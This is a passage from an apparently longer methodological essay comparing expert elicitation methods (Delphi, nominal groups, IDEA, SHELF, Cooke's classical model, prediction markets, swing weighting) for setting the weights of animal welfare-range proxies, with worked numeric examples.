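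Nobody can test whether the less accurate experts on a proxy panel are the ones who change their answers, and in some cases they wouldn't be. For example, one panellist may know that several laboratories failed to replicate the main experiment on a proxy. She gives the proxy 5 points, while colleagues who haven't heard about the failures give it about 40. If the feedback contains only a median, she is the one under pressure to change her answer.

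### How convergence makes an estimate look certain

In the first round of Dalkey's experiments, the average error of the median answer grew roughly in proportion to the spread of the answers. On questions where the students' average confidence was at least 3 out of 5, the median was typically wrong by a factor of about 1.15 when the answers were closest together, and by a factor of nearly 5 when they were furthest apart.

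Feedback reduced the spread of answers by more than it reduced their error. Dalkey judged that "too much convergence has occurred". A narrow spread in the second round was therefore weaker evidence of accuracy than an equally narrow spread in the first.

This matters a great deal if researchers run a simulation that draws one panellist's weights at a time, because the spread of the weights then becomes part of the uncertainty in the result. In an earlier invented example, pigs scored 1 on both judgment bias and neuron count, while hens scored 1 on judgment bias and 0.2 on neuron count. Suppose five panellists divide 100 points between these two proxies, see that the median for judgment bias is 50, and each move halfway towards it.

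| | Points for judgment bias, first round | Hen's score | Points for judgment bias, last round | Hen's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panellist A | 20 | 0.36 | 35 | 0.48 |
| Panellist B | 40 | 0.52 | 45 | 0.56 |
| Panellist C | 50 | 0.60 | 50 | 0.60 |
| Panellist D | 60 | 0.68 | 55 | 0.64 |
| Panellist E | 90 | 0.92 | 70 | 0.76 |

The hen's average score falls only from 0.62 to 0.61, but the scores now run from 0.48 to 0.76 instead of 0.36 to 0.92, which halves their spread. Suppose a charity would do better to help pigs if a hen's welfare range were less than 0.4 of a pig's. The hen's welfare range falls below that threshold in one run out of five with the first set of weights, but never with the last set, no matter how many times the simulation is run.

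The narrower range is an improvement if the panellists moved because of good arguments, and using the first-round weights would then exaggerate the uncertainty. But if they moved only because they had seen the median, the narrower range gives the charity false confidence.

Even the first-round spread may be too narrow. In two of Dalkey's experiments, the students gave a low, a middle and a high estimate for each question. He turned each person's three estimates into a distribution and added the distributions together. The standard deviation of the combined distribution was, on average, three times that of single estimates. With the spread widened this much, the errors in his main experiments were about the size one would expect from chance.

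Dalkey took this as a sign that people have a range of answers in mind and that a single figure hides it. The students had no difficulty giving three estimates. In one of the two experiments, the median improved on 10 questions after feedback and got worse on 1, although there was no control group. A proxy panel could give three weights in the same way. The experts might still choose ranges that are too narrow, and nobody could check this because there are no true weights to compare them with.

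### Feeding back reasons

Dalkey found that giving students explanations to consider, as well as a median to follow, did not make their answers more accurate. He asked those whose answers fell outside the interquartile range to explain them, then showed the explanations to the whole group. A control group saw only the figures.

This disappointing result doesn't settle whether giving reasons would help a panel of experts. The students were explaining guesses about almanac facts, and Dalkey found it unsurprising that "piling opinion on opinion" brought little benefit. He ran no experiment in which people received new facts. On a proxy panel, an explanation can refer to a study that other members haven't read, and they can then read it. Reasons will therefore probably help most when members disagree about evidence, and least when they disagree about the link between a trait and the intensity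 of feeling.

A facilitator could also separate the effect of the experts' reasons from the effect of the median. The experts would revise their weights after seeing only the reasons in the second round, then again after seeing the median as well in the third. If panellist E stays at 90 after reading everyone's arguments and drops to 70 on seeing the median, the arguments probably didn't persuade him. The separation would be imperfect, since an expert who reads six criticisms of judgment bias as a proxy and one defence can guess what the median is.

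Dalkey proposed weakening the numerical feedback instead. Each person would learn only their percentile, meaning the share of the group that gave a lower answer. An expert at the 90th percentile would know that most of the panel had chosen lower weights but not how much lower, so they would have no exact figure to move to. Dalkey planned to test this idea. Percentile feedback wouldn't remove the discomfort of being an outlier, and it would make it harder to learn from the other experts, because nobody would know whether the others had said 85 or 15.

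### Stopping when the answers are stable

A facilitator who waits for agreement gives the pull of the median more time to work. Scheibe and colleagues suggest stopping when the distribution of answers has stopped changing, whatever its shape. Their procedure is to compare the histograms from two successive rounds:

1. For each point on the scale, find how much the number of people choosing it has changed, ignoring whether it rose or fell.
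2. Add up these changes and divide by two, because each person who moves leaves one point and arrives at another.
3. Divide the result by the number of people on the panel.

For the goal of operating the transport link safely, the changes between the first and second rounds added up to 12, so the net change was 6 people out of 21, or 29 per cent. Between the second and third rounds, the net change was 2 people, or 10 per cent. Scheibe and colleagues treat a change of less than 15 per cent as stable, because about 15 per cent of the people who had already chosen the most common answer still moved. By the third round, eight of the nine goals were stable by this measure.

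This rule allows a panel to finish while still split into two camps, which is a big advantage for proxy weights. However, Scheibe and colleagues acknowledge that the 15 per cent threshold has no basis in statistical theory. The procedure also needs changing for a 100-point scale, on which moving from 50 to 51 would count as much as moving from 10 to 90. Grouping the weights into bands of ten points would help, though a move from 49 to 51 would then count and a move from 41 to 49 would not. The rule would also not detect two experts swapping places.

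Bad feedback can also produce stable answers. The rating for costs, which the experimenters had manipulated, changed by 14 per cent between the second and third rounds. That passed the test, so a facilitator applying the rule would have accepted the rating.

### Publishing the first and last weights together

Publishing the first-round and last-round histograms lets readers see how much the result depends on the revisions, though it doesn't prevent people from conforming. It would be more informative to also publish each panellist's two weights under a code, with a reason for any change. Researchers could then run the simulation a third time, keeping only the revisions that cite new evidence or a specific argument. If panellist A moved from 20 to 35 because a colleague pointed out a study she had missed, and nobody else gave a reason, A's weight would be 35 and the others would keep their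 first weights. In the hen example, the scores would then run from 0.48 to 0.92, which excludes A's original low score but keeps E's high one.

The first-round weights shouldn't be trusted automatically either. An expert may have misread the question and answered about sentience instead of welfare range. Correcting such mistakes is one of the best reasons to have a second round. Experts can also invent a respectable reason for a change they made to fit in, especially if they know that only scientific-sounding reasons will be counted. The facilitator could have two people who don't know the weights judge which reasons are substantive, and publish their disagreements. A charity should rely more on a conclusion that holds in all three histograms than on one that appears only after the panel has converged.

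## The same weighting question under other elicitation methods

A facilitator who worries that experts will move toward the median can ask for a proxy weight in other ways. They could ask only once, let the experts talk to each other, ask for ranges instead of single numbers, or count the answers of experts who have been right about other things more heavily. In the earlier example, five experts gave a proxy 10, 20, 25, 30 and 70 points out of 100 before seeing any feedback. Suppose that the proxy is judgment bias.

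### One survey and an average

The cheapest method is to send each expert one questionnaire and average the answers. Here the mean answer is 31 and the median is 25. The Danish weights for cattle and pig welfare came from single surveys.

The error of the mean is never larger than the average error of the individual answers, so using the mean is never worse, on average, than picking one expert at random. If the right weight is 25, the five experts miss it by 14 points on average, but their mean misses it by 6 because some answers are too high and others too low. This advantage disappears if everyone errs in the same direction. If the right weight is 70, all five answers are too low, and the experts' average error and the error of their mean are both 39 points.

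Experts in a single survey also can't correct a misreading of the question. But they haven't shifted their answers towards each other's, so the spread from 10 to 70 accurately reflects how much they disagree.

### Talking between two private estimates

In the nominal group technique, the experts write down their weights alone, discuss them face to face, and then write down new weights alone. The facilitator takes the mean or median of the second set. During the discussion, anyone can ask the expert who answered 70 what he meant, which is quicker than waiting for a written comment in the next Delphi round. They also know who he is, but the final weights are private, so nobody has to defend them in front of the group.

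*Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets* (Graefe and Armstrong, 2010) reports conflicting results from earlier experiments on numerical estimates. A 1973 experiment found nominal groups more accurate than both ordinary meetings and Delphi panels. A 1981 study found no difference between the methods, and a 1982 study found none between nominal groups and Delphi.

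The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) also puts a discussion between two private estimates, but the experts see how their first estimates compare with everyone else's before they talk. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol* (Hemming, Burgman and colleagues) recommends asking for each quantity in four steps. For judgment bias, an expert would give the lowest plausible weight, the highest plausible weight, a best guess, and how sure she is, from 50 to 100 per cent, that the right weight lies between the first two. Asking for the extremes first makes her consider reasons for unusual answers before she settles on a best guess. The facilitator has to read each range together with the expert's certainty, because an expert who is 60 per cent sure of a range from 10 to 40 is claiming much less than one who is 90 per cent sure of the same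 range.

The discussion is meant to settle what the question means, share evidence and test people's reasoning, not to produce agreement. Hemming and colleagues also suggest holding back background information until after the first estimates, so that experts don't anchor on it. This is awkward for a panel that relies on specialists to summarise the evidence about each proxy. A philosopher who hasn't read the summaries can only guess in the first round, but if she reads them first, her weights may follow the specialists' emphasis.

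Researchers tested the protocol in a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency began in 2011. Adding one discussion to a standard Delphi made the answers more accurate, and performance on earlier questions helped identify the most valuable experts. The tournament's questions all had answers that people could check later. Hemming and colleagues say that structured methods should address scientific questions and not value judgments, and they prefer questions about frequencies. Asking how many of 100 species with a given welfare range would show judgment bias fits this advice better than asking how many points judgment bias deserves as a proxy, though nobody can check either answer.

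Hemming and colleagues allow between two weeks and four months for preparation, then two to six weeks for one group to answer at most 20 or 30 questions. They suggest dividing a longer list between several groups. This wouldn't work well for proxies, since an expert can't divide 100 points among 90 proxies if she has seen only 30.

In the Sheffield method, also known as SHELF, a facilitator leads a workshop in which the experts agree on one probability distribution for the quantity. The distribution represents what a "rational impartial observer" would believe after hearing the discussion, so it doesn't have to match the experts' own opinions. For judgment bias, such an observer might put most of the probability between 10 and 40 points and a little near 70. If the experts disagree because they hold two different theories of consciousness, the distribution can have two peaks.

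However, the experts reach agreement through open discussion. Wilson, Farrow and colleagues (2023) warn in *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* that a few vocal experts may dominate the workshop, that others may defer to people with higher status, and that a workshop on several quantities usually takes days. They tested several ways of combining judgments on questions with known answers, but did not test the Sheffield method.

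Its result would also be hard to use in the simulation that draws one panellist's weights at a time. Separate distributions for each proxy leave out the constraint that an expert who gives judgment bias 70 points has only 30 left for everything else. A simulation using them could draw 60 points each for judgment bias and social learning in the same run. Researchers could scale these down to 50 each, but perhaps no panellist wanted equal weights.

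### An experiment with four methods

Graefe and Armstrong compared nominal groups, Delphi panels, ordinary meetings and prediction markets on the same questions. They randomly assigned 227 students at the University of Pennsylvania to 44 groups, 11 for each method, with four to six people in nearly every group. Each group estimated ten percentages in a one-hour session. For one question, the groups were told that 4.1 per cent of Americans were aged 65 or over in 1900 and had to estimate the percentage in 2000.

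People in the meetings talked until they had a group answer. The nominal groups made private estimates before and after a discussion. The Delphi groups worked at separate computers for two rounds, and between rounds they saw everyone's estimates and comments without names. In the markets, each question had a contract that would pay out according to the correct percentage. Students who thought the price was too low bought shares, which raised the price, and those who thought it was too high sold. The last price was the group's estimate.

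| | Average error, in percentage points | Significantly better than meetings | Significantly worse than meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 5.62 | 2 questions | 0 questions |
| Nominal groups | 5.92 | 1 question | 1 question |
| Prediction markets | 7.07 | 0 questions | 3 questions |
| Meetings | 7.21 | – | – |

The overall differences between the methods were not statistically significant. Only Delphi groups did significantly better than the average of their members' first estimates, and the gain was modest. With 11 groups for each method, the experiment could easily have missed a small advantage. But even if Delphi's lead of 1.6 points over meetings is real and carries over to proxy weights, it is tiny compared with a disagreement that runs from 10 to 70.

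The students all knew roughly the same things, and none had authority over another. Graefe and Armstrong expect structured methods to have a bigger advantage over meetings when people hold different information or differ in rank. Both conditions would apply to a panel of psychologists, neuroscientists and philosophers, so the experiment may understate Delphi's potential benefit to them, though it can't show by how much.

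The students also rated the methods. Nominal groups got the best ratings on seven of eight measures, including satisfaction and cooperation, and markets got the worst on six. Members of Delphi groups reported the most disagreement but were the most confident in their group's answers, while people in meetings were the least confident. A facilitator who needs busy academics to return for a second round has some reason to care about these ratings, though they don't measure accuracy.

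### Asking for a distribution instead of a number

In the probabilistic Delphi, each expert gives five values for a weight instead of one. These are the lowest and highest plausible values and three points in between. For judgment bias, an expert might say that the weight is as likely to be above 25 as below it, has a one in four chance of being below 15 and a one in four chance of being above 40, and is implausible outside 5 to 70. She also writes down her reasons, and the rounds then run much as in any other Delphi. After two or three rounds, the facilitator fits a probability curve to each expert's values and usually averages the curves with equal weight.

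How the facilitator averages the experts' estimates makes a big difference. Suppose one expert is 90 per cent sure that the weight is between 5 and 15, and another is 90 per cent sure that it is between 65 and 75. Averaging the ends of their ranges gives 35 to 45, which both of them think is very unlikely. Averaging their probability distributions puts half the probability around 10 and half around 70, so the disagreement stays visible. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, call averaging the ends of ranges a common and rather severe mistake.

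They also found that ranges can improve the central estimate. In one example, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The average of the experts' middle estimates was 533, but the middle of their combined distribution was close to 200. Across 570 such estimates, the error of the average was typically 1.46 times that of the middle of the equally weighted combination.

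The improvement might be smaller for proxy weights. Nobody can give a proxy more than 100 points, so a few very high guesses can't raise the average as much as they can for a question about thousands of samples. Taking the median of the single weights already removes much of the influence of the expert who answered 70.

Wilson and colleagues object that an equally weighted average of curves doesn't represent any particular person's beliefs. They propose treating the experts' answers as data and using them to update the beliefs of a decision-maker, such as the head of a charity. Their model groups experts who gave similar reasons and assumes that answers within a group are related, so ten people who all rely on one study don't count as ten independent sources.

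Their illustration uses simulated answers about whether a pump would fail in a flood. Eight experts gave probabilities between 0.33 and 0.49, and two with different reasoning gave 0.09 and 0.11. The simple average is 0.35, but the model produces 0.30 because it gives the smaller group more than a fifth of the weight. On a panel with seven people who are convinced that fish suffer and three who are sceptical, this weighting would partly correct for the facilitator's choice of members. But someone has to decide which reasons belong together, and two equally careful facilitators might form different groups.

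Wilson and colleagues tested the model on 45 past studies in which experts had answered questions with known answers. They gave higher scores for assigning a high probability to the true value, and estimated a 0.999 probability that their model scored better on average than equal weighting. The experts in those studies had not gone through a probabilistic Delphi, and the test left out the grouping by reasons, so it supports the way of combining answers more than the whole procedure.

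### Weighting experts by their accuracy

All the methods so far can give each expert equal weight. Roger Cooke's classical model gives more weight to experts who do well on calibration questions, which are questions from their field whose answers the facilitator knows or will learn. For both these and the questions of real interest, each expert gives a middle estimate and a range that she thinks has a 90 per cent chance of containing the answer.

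The model multiplies two scores. The first, statistical accuracy, measures how plausible an expert's results would be if her probabilities were right. If 7 of her 10 ranges missed the answer, for example, her score would be close to zero, because someone whose ranges each had a 90 per cent chance of containing the answer would miss at least 7 about once in 110,000 attempts. The second, information, is higher for narrower distributions, since anyone can avoid missing by giving enormous ranges. Experts whose accuracy falls below a cut-off get no weight, and the rest get weight in proportion to the product of their scores.

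The model combines whole distributions, but single answers can show how much the weights affect the result. Suppose the experts who gave judgment bias 10, 20, 25, 30 and 70 points earn weights of 0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0 and 0, respectively. The panel's answer is then 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 20 + 0.2 × 25 = 16. Reversing the weights gives 0.2 × 25 + 0.3 × 30 + 0.5 × 70 = 49, and weighting the experts equally gives 31.

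There is good evidence that experts' accuracy needs checking. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert elicitation*, report that fewer than a third of the experts in 33 studies were statistically accurate. The studies dated from 2006 to 2015, and each had 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 calibration questions. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, found that weighting experts by accuracy beat weighting them equally in 32 of the 33 studies, but this comparison used the same questions that had set the weights.

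A fairer test uses some of the questions to set the weights and the rest to score them. Colson and Cooke used 80 per cent for the weights. In a study with ten questions, there are 45 ways to choose eight, so they calculated the weights 45 times, scored each set on the two questions left out, and averaged the results. Accuracy weights did better in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the probability of a result at least this favourable would be about 0.001.

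Cooke and colleagues later extended the test to 49 studies with 530 experts, and accuracy weights did better than equal weights in 42 of them. Most of the advantage came from narrower distributions. On the questions left out, the average statistical accuracy was 0.43 with accuracy weights and 0.54 with equal weights. Someone who mainly wants to avoid false confidence might reasonably prefer equal weights, even though their combined score is lower.

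Earlier tests had given mixed results. In one, accuracy weights performed better in only 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Many of these tests left out one question at a time, which Colson and Cooke argue biases the results against the model. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80 per cent chance of landing heads and another gives it 20 per cent, and the coin lands heads as often as tails. In a simplified version of the model, the two experts deserve equal weight. Leaving out one tail makes the first expert look four times as credible as the second, so the combined forecast for the missing tail falls from 50 per cent to 32. Leaving out a head makes the second expert look more credible instead, so the weights always shift towards the expert who does worse on the missing question.

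Wilson and colleagues also left out one question at a time when they compared their own model with Cooke's. They estimated a probability of only 0.66 that their model was better, and the coin example suggests that even this may be too high. Cooke is an author of both favourable tests, so it would be valuable for another team to replicate the 80 per cent test.

Cooke and colleagues also tested whether the differences between experts were due to luck by shuffling the answers among the members of each panel. If luck explained the differences, shuffling should leave measures such as the best member's score much the same. The real panels differed from the shuffled ones by far more than chance would explain, so some experts were better than others, at least across the questions in a single study.

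The model can give nearly all the weight to a few experts on a panel. In 12 of the 33 studies, one version of the accuracy weights gave the same result as using the best expert alone. For proxy weights, this would mean recruiting people from several disciplines and then using only one person's judgments.

### Are there calibration questions for proxies?

Comparative cognition could supply some of the calibration questions. Before a laboratory publishes a judgment bias study in hens, a facilitator could ask the panel what percentage of the hens approached when they heard the ambiguous tone. Ten such questions about unpublished results in pigs, fish and bees would match the number used in most of Cooke's studies. The facilitator would have to exclude experts who already knew the results, which may be hard in a small field.

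These questions would test whether an expert knows how animals behave, but not whether she can judge what the behaviour shows about how intensely they feel. She could predict the hens' choices perfectly and still be wrong about what those choices show.

Knowing which animals have a trait shouldn't affect its weight. In the 2023 proposal, each species' score comes from the literature review, and the panel only has to judge how much a difference in scores matters. Calibration questions about unpublished results would therefore give the most influence to people who are good at scoring species, which the panel doesn't do.

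The choice of questions could also determine the answer. Suppose the three experts who gave judgment bias the lowest weights are psychologists who run such experiments, and the other two are neuroscientists. Questions about hens' choices might produce the weights that lead to 16, while questions about unpublished brain scans of people in pain might produce the weights that lead to 49. It isn't obvious which set of questions is right.

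Some questions would come closer to the link with experience. A facilitator could ask how much a drug that relieves anxiety in humans will change pigs' responses to the ambiguous tone, which bears on whether a mood is involved. They could also ask how closely people's results on a human version of the test will match their reports of how strong their moods are. The second question is about intensity, but only about differences in intensity between humans, nearly all of whom have the trait.

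Calibration questions might still help detect overconfidence. An expert whose ranges for hens, pigs and bees are nearly always too narrow may also be too sure about her proxy weights. The facilitator could show each expert her own results before she gives any weights, and then count everyone's answers equally. Whether people who learn to widen their ranges for animal behaviour also widen them for proxy weights is an open question.

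### Betting on a proxy weight

The same problem is more obvious in a prediction market. Suppose a contract pays one dollar for each point that judgment bias deserves, and the price is 31 dollars. The expert who thinks it deserves 70 points should buy. But nobody can ever establish how many points it deserves, so the organisers can't pay him, and he has no financial reason to reveal what he thinks.

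The organisers could promise to pay traders according to the median weight that a Delphi panel gives two years later. Traders would then be forecasting the panel's median. If the price is 31, someone who is sure that the right weight is 70 but expects the panel to say 25 should sell, which pushes the price away from the weight she thinks is right.

A market on experimental results would work better. A contract could pay out if salmon show judgment bias in a planned study, and its price would help researchers estimate an unknown score. This would improve the evidence about salmon without changing the proxy's weight.

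Markets have done well where there is a result to bet on. Graefe and Armstrong cite a comparison with 964 American presidential election polls, in which the market was closer to the result 74 per cent of the time. The advantage disappeared when researchers averaged the polls and adjusted them for their tendency to swing too far. *Prediction Markets versus Alternative Methods* describes a field experiment in which markets and Delphi did equally well on long-term forecasts.

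A market price also comes without an explanation. Green, Armstrong and Graefe (2007), in *Methods to Elicit Forecasts from Groups*, think the reasons given in a Delphi are likely to reassure users who dislike the "black box" of a market. For proxy weights, the reasons matter more for scrutiny than for reassurance, because they are the only part of the answer that a critic can examine.

### Swing weighting and pairwise comparison

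Whichever method the facilitator chooses, the experts need a clear question about weights. Asking how important a proxy is without stating its range of scores leads to a well-known error.

Suppose the highest neuron count among the species in a comparison is 2 billion. An animal with 1 billion neurons scores 0.5, and if neuron count has a weight of 20 points, it contributes 10 points to that animal's total. If researchers add a species with 4 billion neurons, the first animal's score falls to 0.25 and neuron count contributes 5 points, though nobody has learned anything new about the animal or neurons. To keep the contribution the same, the weight of neuron count has to double relative to the other proxies. An expert who was asked only how important neurons are has no reason to double it, and people tend to adjust their importance ratings too little when the range changes.

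Swing weighting avoids this by building the range into the question:

1. Imagine a species with the lowest possible score on every proxy.
2. Choose the proxy for which a change from the lowest score to the highest should raise the estimate of welfare range the most, and give that change 100 points.
3. Rate the same change on each of the other proxies in comparison with the first.
4. Divide each rating by the total.

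If an expert gives judgment bias 100 points, social learning 60 and boredom-like behaviour 40, the total is 200 and her weights are 50, 30 and 20 per cent. The facilitator has to tell her what the lowest and highest scores stand for, such as no neurons and 2 billion neurons. The method can require her to imagine a species that probably couldn't exist, such as one with the highest neuron count ever found and no ability to learn, and she may refuse to say what its welfare range would be.

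In a pairwise comparison, the expert considers two proxies at a time and says how many times as much weight one should have as the other. This is easier than thinking about ten proxies at once, and it can reveal inconsistencies. If she says that judgment bias should count twice as much as social learning, and social learning one and a half times as much as boredom-like behaviour, judgment bias should count three times as much as boredom-like behaviour. If she says five times instead, the facilitator can point this out and let her decide which answer to change.

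If she keeps all three answers, she can reconcile them in a standard way by taking the geometric mean of each proxy's ratios, which gives weights of about 60, 25 and 14 per cent. If her answer of five were three instead, the weights would be 55, 27 and 18 per cent. Three proxies require 3 pairwise questions and ten require 45, so a long list needs a shortcut, such as comparing every other proxy with judgment bias and adding a few extra pairs as a check. Pairwise questions also have to state the ranges, or they will produce the same error as importance ratings.

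### Panels of language models

Some researchers have replaced the experts with language models. In Khan and Prithula's *PSI-Delphi* (December 2025), three models from different companies scored six things, including students, data and institutions, on how much protection they deserve in the regulation of education. The scores ran from 5 to 10. After one round of feedback, the models gave identical scores to four of the six, but the study had no human panel or known answers to compare them with. One model's explanation described lowering its score for institutions from 7, whereas the published results show an increase from 5 to 5.5, so such explanations are poor evidence of why a score changed. The main objection is that answers from one model share its errors, so asking it 20 times doesn't produce 20 independent opinions. Models from different companies may also have learned from much the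 same texts, in which case they could agree about nociceptors just because they repeat what people most often write about them. Khan and Prithula recommend the method for early exploration, with human experts checking the results. It could also be a cheap way to find ambiguous wording in a questionnaire before the real panel sees it.

### The methods side by side

The costs below are rough comparisons for a panel of the same size.

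| Method | Anonymity | Discussion | Treatment of disagreement | Known answers needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single survey | Yes | None | Averaged, with the original spread intact | No | Lowest |
| Nominal group | Only for the estimates | Face to face | Averaged after private revision | No | One meeting |
| Delphi | Yes | Written | Averaged or reported after several rounds | No | Several questionnaires |
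| IDEA | Only for the estimates | In person or remote | Averaged after private revision | Only if accuracy sets the weights | Two rounds and a discussion |
| Sheffield | No | Workshop | Experts agree on one distribution | No | Up to several days together |
| Probabilistic Delphi | Yes | Written | Distributions averaged or reconciled | No | Several longer questionnaires |
| Classical model | Only for the estimates | Optional | Accurate experts count more, and some not at all | Yes | Extra questions for every expert |
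| Prediction market | Yes | Usually none | Trading produces one price | Yes | Software, training and prizes |
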